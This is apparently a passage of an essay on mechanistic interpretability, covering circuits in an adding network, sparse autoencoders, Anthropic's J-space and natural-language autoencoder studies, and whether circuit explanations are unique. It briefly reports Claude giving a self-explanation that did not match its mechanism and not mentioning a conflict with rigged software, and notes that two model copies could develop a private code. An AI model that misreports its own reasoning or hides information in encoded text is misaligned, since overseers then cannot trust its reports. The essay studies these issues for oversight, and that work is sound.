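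2. It adds the angles. It has only their cosines and sines, so it relies on the identity cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and a similar one for the sine. In this case (−0.468)(−0.914) − (−0.884)(0.405) = 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2°. The two angles add up to a full turn plus 38.2°, so the method deals with going past 113 automatically.
3. It compares the result with every possible answer. The score for an answer c is the cosine of the difference between its angle and 38.2°. The angle for 17 is also 38.2°, so 17 scores 1, the highest possible.
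4. It does the same with four more frequencies (35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the scores and picks the answer with the highest total.

One frequency wouldn't be enough. With k = 14, moving eight places along the clock adds 8 × 14 / 113 of a turn, which is almost exactly one full turn, so 25 scores nearly as well as 17. The other frequencies separate them:

| Frequency | Score for 17 | Score for 18 | Score for 25 |
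|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

These totals count all five frequencies equally, while the real network gives some of them more weight.

Nanda and colleagues first suspected that the network used this method because its activity rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. They tested this by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies sharply raised the error rate, and removing all five left the network no better than chance. Removing everything except the five lowered the error by 70%, which meant the parts their explanation left out had been making the network slightly worse.

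Nanda and colleagues also replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with the formulas their explanation predicted. The error rose by 3% and accuracy didn't change. The remaining 79 neurons fitted the formulas less well, and the whole explanation accounts for about 95% of the variation in the network's final scores. Their account of the mechanism is therefore nearly complete, although they call the algorithm fully reverse-engineered.

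Multiplication on the same clock seemed harder to explain. Earlier researchers had found networks using nearly every frequency, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent mess to how they analysed the network. Multiplication becomes addition if each number is written as a power of the same number. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so 9 × 27 is 3⁵, or 243, which is 17 on the 113-hour clock. When the numbers are ordered by exponent instead of size, a few frequencies stand out again, and the network turns out to be adding exponents.

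Even for addition, networks can learn methods other than the circle method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings produced different circuits.

### What changed before the test scores did

The adding network soon got every training question right but still failed most new ones. Its accuracy on new questions jumped to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

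Once Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the finished network used, they could go back and look for them in earlier versions. They found three phases:

1. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training answers and made no use of the five frequencies.
2. From 1,400 to 9,400 passes, it gradually built the circle method alongside the memorised answers. Removing the five frequencies now did more and more harm, even on questions the network had memorised. Its test results hardly moved.
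3. From 9,400 to 14,000 passes, it lost the memorised answers, and its test accuracy jumped.

Training penalised large weights, which favoured the circle method because it needs smaller weights than memorising thousands of separate answers. Without this penalty or something like it, the networks never switched from memorising to the circle method. This fits Freeborn's expectation that a single rule will replace a patchwork when something in training favours simplicity.

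For 8,000 training passes, anyone who looked only at the test scores would have thought the network was learning nothing new, which is a good argument for looking inside the network. But the researchers knew what to look for only because they had already decoded the finished network, and even then they had no general way to predict when the test scores would jump.

### Features in a language model

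Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to decode how a tiny network does one task. A language model does a vast number of tasks, and a single neuron in it often represents more than one thing. Researchers therefore look for patterns of activity across many neurons, called features, that each represent one thing. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, represents the Golden Gate Bridge.

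Suppose that a model has two neurons and three features. French text produces the activity (1, 0), legal text produces (−0.5, 0.87) and poetry produces (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron reacts to all three, so it is hard to identify the text from that neuron alone. But if the activity of the two neurons is (0.5, 0.87), the simplest way to produce it is to add the French and legal activities, so the text is probably a legal document in French.

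In a real model nobody knows the features in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns them by trying to rebuild the model's activity from as few patterns as possible. It approximates the activity x as

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where each d is the pattern for one feature and each f, which is never negative, is how strongly that feature is present. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

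‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first part measures how far x̂ is from x. The second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. The autoencoder's features come without labels, so researchers have to work out what each one means, usually by reading the texts in which it is most active.

An attribution graph shows how features work together on a single prompt. It lists the active features and estimates how much each one strengthened or weakened the others and the final output. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using features found with a method similar to a sparse autoencoder.

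In one case, researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Although the model produces one word at a time, the graph suggested that it selected a possible rhyme before starting the second line, rather than when it neared the end. A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in another rhyme, such as "habit".

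Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in a successful graph, the features don't capture all of the model's activity, and the method doesn't explain why the model attends to particular earlier words. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so a graph of one couplet doesn't show how the model writes couplets in general.

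### The words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study that started from the global workspace theory of human consciousness. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that the other systems can read. People can usually put the contents of this workspace into words, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for activity in Claude that the model was ready to put into words, even if it never did.

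They call their tool the Jacobian lens. Imagine nudging the activity at one layer very slightly and measuring how this changes the activity at the last layer, both at the current word and at later ones. On a single prompt, the change might reflect something peculiar to that text. The researchers therefore averaged it over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂(activity at the last layer) / ∂(activity at this layer).

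Each layer has its own J, a large table of numbers. Multiplying a layer's activity by its J gives a rough estimate of what that activity tends to contribute to the last layer. The model's usual final step then converts the estimate into a ranked list of words. The top words are those that the activity generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

When Claude processes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lists for its middle layers include "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in that order.

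The researchers call activity made up of a few of these word patterns the J-space. About 25 patterns are active at a time, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. But this small part has a large influence. In one experiment, Claude had to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers split their representation of each item into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside it. Swapping in another item's J-space part put that item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the part outside.

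The swaps don't always work. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated step, like the one about the spider, replacing that step produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter summary, uses as its main example a swap of "France" for "China" that changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. This example makes the method look more reliable than it was. In the full test, which also covered months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 cases, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved concepts that had barely appeared in the lens before the swap. The model may handle those concepts outside the J-space, or the lens may not be reading them properly.

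### What Claude can do without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space to see what it is for. At every word, they removed the ten most active patterns from a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Claude still wrote fluently, and did about as well as before at multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, and finding answers in a passage. But it correctly answered almost none of the questions that involved an unstated step. It did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at translation, summaries, sonnets and trivia questions without answer options. Its performance on school maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because it then had less to keep track of internally.

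Claude can use the same information both inside and outside the J-space. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then identified the passage's language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in good Spanish.

Line lengths gave a similar result. When Claude continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it has to keep track of how many characters it has used, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and Claude answered 46. When they swapped every count in the forties for one in the sixties, Claude answered 65, but the same swap did not change where it broke lines.

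So the lens can miss a computation that the model routinely carries out, even if the result appears in the model's output. It also can name only concepts that have a single item in the model's vocabulary, and it doesn't show how the listed words relate to one another. It finds little that makes sense in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues also can't predict which tasks will use the J-space.

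The lens is also better at showing the steps of a computation than the processes that connect them. Swapping "spider" for "ant" shows that Claude uses the animal to find the number of legs, but not how Claude gets from webs to spiders or from spiders to eight.

### What the neuroscientists made of it

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond to the study, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the version of global workspace theory that inspired it. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They are particularly struck that the J-space emerged in training without anyone designing it, and they take this as a sign that a workspace may be a general solution to the problem of using information flexibly.

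Research on people also suggested tests. In one, Claude read a passage that hinted at France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, then had to name either the implied country or a different one. When the researchers removed the pattern for "France" from the earlier part of the workspace layers, Claude could still name France, but when it had to name a different country, it failed about five times as often. People likewise seem to need conscious control to hold back an obvious answer.

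Dehaene and Naccache also list many differences. The brain's workspace sustains its own activity through loops, while a language model passes information forward through its layers and can loop back only by reading what it has written. Estimates of human working memory are usually three or four items, compared with about 25 word patterns in Claude, though these seem to amount to around six separate ideas. Claude also has no body and doesn't form lasting memories of its conversations.

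The commentary argues that tools like the lens can settle whether language models are only "superficial parrots", because researchers no longer have to judge from behaviour alone. This seems right for the spider question, since a model that merely repeated a familiar string of words wouldn't change its answer to 6 when someone swapped in an ant. But the commentary also warns against assuming that a model's explanations of itself always describe its mechanism. People often invent explanations for what they do, and Claude described carrying the 1 when it had added 36 and 59 by another method.

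Neel Nanda, who led the study of the adding network and now runs a team at Google DeepMind, repeated the main experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and reported similar results in a separate commentary. He isn't surprised that such a space exists, since a model that solves a problem in several steps has to keep the intermediate results somewhere. He considers the lens a useful but rough way to read them, and expects it to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there.

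### Turning activity into sentences

A list of words leaves the reader to guess much of the meaning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) described a way to turn a model's activity into whole paragraphs. These paragraphs are hard to check because researchers have no known correct descriptions to compare them with. If a paragraph says that the model is planning a rhyme, researchers can't tell whether that is true just by looking at the underlying numbers.

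Their solution uses two modified copies of the model. The first receives the activity at one word and one layer, and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activity. If the description leaves out something important, the second copy should do badly. The researchers train both copies together to make the reconstruction as close as possible, and score the result as

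1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average activity).

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well without being readable or true. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled as the score rose. To prevent this, the researchers first trained the copies on ordinary summaries of the text the model had been reading. They then checked for a hidden code by rewording the finished descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' plain meaning.

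The researchers also returned to the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6. The description of its activity at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description to be about a mouse, replacing "carrots" with "cheese" and "habit" with "house". They then used the second copy to turn both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's activity. The intervention worked about half the time, and the new line usually ended in "mouse" or "house". Some of the other lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

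Descriptions of a model's activity seem most useful for suggesting what to investigate. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum using software that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the software and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this, with a feature for "ends in 91" outweighing one for "ends in 92".

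The same descriptions contain many false statements. One description, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims were more often true when they were about a text's broad subject rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several nearby words. Deleting a true claim usually worsened the reconstruction score more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too unreliable to check individual claims.

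Researchers can check a claim about the text against the text. A claim that the model suspects or intends something needs separate evidence, such as the graph in the case of the sum. Even a true description would be only part of an explanation, because it might show that the model is representing a rabbit but not how the model arrived at it.

### How much of a large model this explains

The evidence suggests that researchers can explain only a small share of a frontier model's behaviour, though there is no agreed figure. They have traced parts of the computation behind selected behaviours, mostly on short prompts. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that this gap may widen as models grow.

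The percentages in these studies don't measure how much of a network's mechanism people have recovered. Reconstructing 70% of the variation in activity at one layer doesn't mean explaining 70% of what the model does. If swapping an intermediate step changes 70% of answers, researchers have found a step that the model uses, but they may know nothing about what happens before or after it. Some of these methods can also give misleading results, so part of what researchers think they have recovered may be wrong.

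Researchers know what a complete explanation of the adding network would involve. They can write formulas for its parts, replace the parts with those formulas, and check the results on all 12,769 questions. Nobody has such formulas for a frontier model, or a list of everything people might ask it. Researchers also disagree about whether such a complete explanation is worth pursuing.

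## Is there a single mechanism to recover?

When Nanda and colleagues replaced most of the adding network's neurons with formulas, the network still added correctly. That is good evidence for their explanation, unless a quite different explanation would have passed the same test. Statisticians would ask whether the explanation is identifiable. A model is identifiable if different values of its unknowns always predict different data, so that with enough data only one set of values fits.

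The gardener's formula shows how this can fail. A plant grows 2 centimetres for each litre of water and half a centimetre for each gram of fertiliser. Suppose the gardener always stirs 4 grams of fertiliser into each litre, so that each litre adds 2 + 4 × 0.5 = 4 centimetres. From the records alone, a statistician can't distinguish this plant from one that gains 4 centimetres from the water and nothing from the fertiliser, or one that gains nothing from the water and 1 centimetre from each gram. Any values with a₁ + 4a₂ = 4 fit. Records of a million more plants wouldn't help, but a few plants that got plain water would. (In Armstrong and Mindermann's puzzle about planners and rewards, not even that kind of extra observation helps.)

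### Two circuits for one answer

Explanations of a neural network can have the same problem, even though researchers can see every weight. Take XOR, or "exclusive or", which returns 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network computes it from inputs x and y using four neurons, each of which passes on zero if its total is negative:

A = x + y, B = x + y − 1, C = x − y, D = y − x.

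The network answers 1 if A − 2B + C + D is more than 0.5, and 0 if it isn't.

| x | y | A | B | C | D | A − 2B | C + D | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network still gets every answer right if someone deletes either C and D or A and B. The A–B circuit computes "at least one, but not both", while the C–D circuit computes "x without y, or y without x". The two circuits share no neurons and are the same size, so a preference for small circuits doesn't help to choose between them. Of the 15 possible circuits, six get every answer right when the other neurons are deleted.

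A single neuron's function can also be ambiguous. Neuron A takes the values 0, 1 and 2. If 1 and 2 both count as "on", it computes OR, and if only 2 counts, it computes AND. Both readings fit the whole network's outputs, because C and D already determine them.

### Counting the explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) made this kind of count for networks that had learned XOR and other logical functions. They chose networks small enough to check nearly everything, and tried both strategies that researchers use on larger ones.

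The first strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The test of this strategy ran every possible circuit as if it were the whole network and kept those that made no mistakes. It then searched for every way of reading each circuit's neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activity. In an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons, 85 circuits made no mistakes. They had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

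The second strategy is to choose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. The researchers took a formula for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. To test a candidate, they replaced a group's activity with its activity on a different input and checked whether the output changed as the formula required. They tried only two formulas on this network, and both could be matched to groups of neurons that passed the test perfectly, in 159 different ways in total.

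As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit.

Some of these rival explanations are trivial, since adding one harmless connection to a circuit makes it count as a different circuit. But not all of them are, because two different formulas passed the stricter test in the same network. A better reason for optimism is that the number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, up to four. Spare capacity seems to be part of the problem, and a language model may have less of it because it has to use its neurons for so many tasks.

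It doesn't seem to be enough, though. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested small language models on questions with an unstated step. For one question about *The Lion King*, the answer was Scar and the unstated step was Simba. Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set their activity to what it is when the model is asked only who the main character is. The model then answered "Simba". Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tried them all. In one model, four neurons could be enough to change the answer. Across three models, changing all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer for 28 questions. For 17 of these, at least two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This was more frequent when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, though Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the results.

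### Matching any algorithm to any network

The second strategy relies on causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's activity into the algorithm's variables and intervening on either one has the matching effect on the other.

Suppose a network is given four letters and must say whether the first pair matches if and only if the second pair does. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. For K K M N the results are "yes" and "no", so the answer is no. For P Q R R they are "no" and "yes", so the answer is also no. If researchers put the first result from P Q R R into the run on K K M N, both results are now "no", and the answer should become yes. They repeat this with many pairs of inputs and count how often the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

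A network may spread the result of checking a pair across several neurons. Researchers therefore train a map that converts a layer's activity into a new list of numbers, make the swap there, and convert the list back into activity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild conditions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it.

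Two of the conditions do most of the work. The activity at each layer must still differ for every input, and some activity at each layer must lead to each possible answer. A powerful enough map can then run the algorithm itself. It can identify the input from the activity, work out what the algorithm's variables would be, and after a swap supply whatever activity makes the network give the required answer. The map may amount to a lookup table, and the match then reveals almost nothing about the network. (The other conditions are that the inputs can be listed, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that it solves the task.)

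Unlike the theorem, the experiments included networks that couldn't do the task. On a version of the matching-pairs task, complicated maps matched an untrained network to the algorithm in over 80% of swaps. Another task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Complicated maps matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for this task in 100% of swaps, even though the models couldn't complete the sentences correctly.

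When Sutter and colleagues trained one of these maps on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with others, it did badly. A map that captured how the network represents the order of the names should also have worked on new names. So testing a map on unfamiliar cases catches at least some false matches in practice. The researchers also couldn't train a map to match one odd algorithm for the matching task, although by the theorem a suitable map exists.

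Philosophers had already met this problem. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recall an early proposal that a physical system runs a program if some mapping pairs its states with the program's states in the right order. Critics replied that such mappings are far too easy to find. Geiger and colleagues think that causal abstraction is still the right account of what it is to run an algorithm, and that researchers should use generalisation and prediction to decide which mappings to allow.

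### What a simple map assumes

Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, which can rotate a layer's activity but compute little else. They therefore assume that the network stores each variable along its own directions, like the patterns for French and legal text in the earlier example.

That may often be true, but there is evidence that models store some information in other ways. If a linear map fails, either the network doesn't use the algorithm or it stores the variables nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues faced this ambiguity in the matching task. Linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at the first, which suggests that the network no longer held the separate results there, but more complicated maps found them at every layer. We can't tell which maps were right without already knowing something about how the network stores information.

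Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one experiment, such a map let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

### Donkey Kong transistors

Even a method that gives only one explanation may give a wrong one. We can check by using it on a system whose workings are already known. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did this with the 6502, a chip that ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors as it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and studied the simulated chip with the standard methods of neuroscience.

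One method is to destroy a part and see what stops working. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of another 1,565 made no difference. The other 385 were necessary for some games but not others. These transistors make up simple devices, such as circuits for adding two digits, which one game happened to need at start-up and another didn't. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from these results that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

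The experiment was sound, since removing those transistors does stop Donkey Kong. The mistake would be in the description of what the transistors do. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, although they knew that none of these had anything directly to do with brightness.

Some methods detected real features of the chip, including its clock signal. But none led to the account that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers to an adder and stores the result. In Marr's terms, Jonas and Kording had perfect access to the hardware but didn't find the algorithm. They suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. The adding network performed only one operation, which may partly explain why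 Nanda and colleagues succeeded with it.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

An untrained neural network is also a useful test, because it has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models and on copies with random weights. They scored the features with a common automatic test, in which a language model describes a feature from examples, then uses the description to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activate the feature.

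For a model with 6.9 billion weights, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained model. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random code every time it appeared. In an ordinary random network, a word's code stays the same, so a feature can respond to "Tuesday" and be very easy to describe. The test therefore measures whether a feature is easy to describe, regardless of whether the model learned it. But features from the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, while those from the trained model became less tied to particular words in later layers.

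*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading designs tested accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. On activity from real models, autoencoders partly fixed at random values did about as well as fully trained ones, even at editing a model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). When an edit makes Claude claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge, that is still evidence that the edited pattern affects what the model writes about bridges, but not that the autoencoder has divided the model's activity into the parts the model itself uses.

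Causal interventions on a trained model can mislead too. In another of Yavuz's experiments, a small model chose the capital of a country from two options. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the 12 neurons the values they had for other countries had no effect. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, so they probably carried no information about particular capitals, and the model needed their constant signal to work properly. The first intervention alone would have suggested that these neurons help the model recall capitals.

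### The dead salmon and its cure

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that appeared to respond. They did this to show how testing many spots can produce false positives. If a scientist tests 1,000 spots and accepts any result that chance would produce 5% of the time, about 50 will pass by luck.

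*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs a similar reform, starting with a test against random networks. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights. If n of the copies score at least as well as the trained network, then

p = (1 + n) / (B + 1).

If 7 of 100 copies do as well as the trained network, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty copies are enough to get below the threshold if none of them does as well, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

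In one trial, the researchers trained probes to tell from a language model's activity whether a film review was positive. The probes beat guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes trained on copies of the model with random weights. A random network still gives "awful" and "superb" different codes, and the probe presumably learns which codes go with positive reviews. In another trial, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the model's activity when given their names. Much of this information was already in the codes for the words, before the model had processed them. Probes on the trained model's later layers did clearly better than probes on random ones, so the model seems to compute something about geography, though less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

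This test is easy to run, and researchers should use it routinely. However, it won't distinguish between the two XOR circuits, because both would easily beat a random network. In such cases, *Dead Salmons* recommends that researchers state in advance which questions an explanation must answer and which kinds of explanation they will consider, then report every explanation that fits.

### Are the rivals really different?

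Many of these explanations may be the same one in different words. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this seems to be so. The task was to copy a sequence, so a model given "A B C D … A B C" should produce D. The study extracted 75 circuits from five language models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialised, with larger ones for rarer words, but connections that appeared only in the rare-word circuits also helped with common words. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits was enough for at least 99% of their performance. Activity from common and rare words was also interchangeable. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks trained to use two different rules.

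Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reports the opposite for GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the task of working out who receives the mango. Mahale ran a standard tool with thousands of combinations of settings, all from published work. Of the 7,561 resulting circuits, 48% placed the behaviour mainly in the model's early layers and 44% in its late layers. The typical pair shared only 4% of their connections and got different questions right. This is a problem for anyone who wants to submit a circuit to a regulator as evidence, which was Mahale's concern. It is less clear that the circuits are equally good rival explanations. A third had only ten connections, and circuits that small were right about half the time, so many were just poor explanations. All the largest circuits supported the same claim, but so did random circuits of the same size.

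Choosing a different level of detail doesn't automatically help. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were similar across examples of a task, but also across unrelated tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied across its examples.

Only some rival circuits are equivalent, and researchers have to test which ones. If two circuits carry out the same steps through different connections, as the copying circuits apparently do, it is reasonable to call them one mechanism. The two XOR circuits share only the function they compute, and anyone could have learned that the network computes XOR from its inputs and outputs.

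### More interventions

Further tests do distinguish between the XOR circuits. When both inputs are 1, the network's total is 0. Forcing neuron C to 1, the value it has when only x is 1, raises the total to 1 and changes the answer. Someone who thought that only A and B mattered would have predicted no change. When both inputs are 0, forcing A to 1 also changes the answer, so the account in which only C and D matter is wrong too. A similar test of D leaves only the account that includes all four neurons. *Dead Salmons* gives a proof for an even simpler network, and points out that adding questions can never increase the number of explanations that answer all of them perfectly.

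The best reply is to find an intervention that separates the two explanations, like the plain-water test missing from the gardener's records. But finding one was easy here because the network has four neurons and I built it. A group of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets, and backup pathways may matter only for some inputs, so researchers often won't know which intervention would separate two explanations. Méloux and colleagues' second strategy already included interventions, and 159 matches remained.

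The account that won is also just a description of the whole network. In that sense, every network has exactly one mechanism, which its weights fully specify. But there may be more than one shorter account that a person could follow.

### Settling for prediction and control

Méloux and colleagues consider whether uniqueness matters. Physicists readily use either the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian formulation of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but predict the same motions. Similarly, when critics objected that a popular method for locating algorithms might work by activating normally dormant pathways, its defenders replied, in part, that its explanations still let people predict and control the model.

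That is a respectable aim, but it means giving up the claim to have found the mechanism. Engineers could use Carnot's theory to improve their engines even though it wrongly treated heat as a fluid. Someone who defends the A–B account of the XOR network only because it gives the right outputs has no grounds for saying the network uses A and B rather than C and D.

Control without the mechanism is also harder to get than this reply suggests. An engineer who trusted the A–B account and wanted to stop the network computing XOR would delete those two neurons, and every answer would stay the same. A physicist doesn't run this risk in choosing between the two formulations of mechanics, because they agree about every experiment. Rival explanations of a network usually agree only on the tests that somebody has run. An engineer who wants reliable control therefore has to keep ruling out rivals, much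 as someone looking for the true mechanism would.

Researchers can still make smaller claims without a unique explanation. For the *Lion King* question, Yavuz took four different groups of four neurons that each made one of the models write "Simba". All four groups included the same two neurons, so researchers can conclude that those two probably matter without deciding which group is "the circuit".

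## Is testing a machine enough, or must people know how it works?

Nobody has recovered the full mechanism of a large neural network, and even a small part of one may fit several rival explanations. Companies sell these systems anyway, relying mostly on tests. Doctors have long prescribed some drugs without knowing how they work. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but it was 1971 before John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and fever.

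Tests can miss serious harm if they leave out some of the people who will use a drug. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. Nobody had properly tested its effects on unborn children, and about 10,000 babies suffered severe birth defects. Preventing such harm didn't require knowing how the drug caused it. American regulators approved thalidomide in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, with strict rules to keep pregnant women from taking it. Biologists didn't identify the protein through which it causes birth defects until 2010.

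### Trusting a reliable process

In 2018 the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended this kind of trust for computer simulations. They argued that a scientist can be justified in believing a simulation's result without being able to follow the calculation, as long as the process behind it gives true results most of the time. Evidence that it does could include checks against measurements, agreement with other models, a record of past successes and the judgement of experts. People trust thermometers on similar grounds. The view fits neural networks less well, because nobody chose their weights, while the builders of a simulation usually choose its equations.

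A record of successes supports only a limited amount of trust. Suppose a system fails in a share p of the cases it will meet, and an examiner tests it on n of those cases, picked at random. The chance that it passes every test is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A system that fails 3% of the time (p = 0.03) has about a 0.05 chance of passing 100 tests in a row (n = 100). So if the system passes all 100, the examiner can be fairly confident that it fails less than 3% of the time. To be equally confident that it fails less than once in a million cases, she would need it to pass about three million tests without failing. She also has to pick her tests from the cases the system will really meet. For example, testing thalidomide on a million men would not have shown its effects in pregnancy.

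### Is a readable mechanism out of reach?

The case for testing is stronger if there is no realistic alternative. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that a readable mechanism is probably too much to hope for. They compare AI models to other complex systems, such as the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person could keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such a short description captured what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model.

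They also worry that a short explanation would leave out the unusual cases that no simple rule covers. A model needs much of its complexity for these cases, and dangerous failures often happen in them.

They also cite the field's past results. One popular method is meant to highlight the parts of a picture that matter most to an image classifier, but the highlighted parts barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, used for a single task. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so other parts of the model must also have been involved.

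A system's size is a good reason to doubt that a complete explanation of it could fit on a page, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a partial one could be useful. Carnot's formula leaves out nearly everything about a steam engine, but engineers can still use it to improve the engine. Unusual cases are a problem for testing too, because a case rare enough to be left out of a summary will probably be missing from the test.

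Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to do more than run tests. They propose working from the top down. Researchers would find patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns without tracing the circuits behind them.

### What tests leave out

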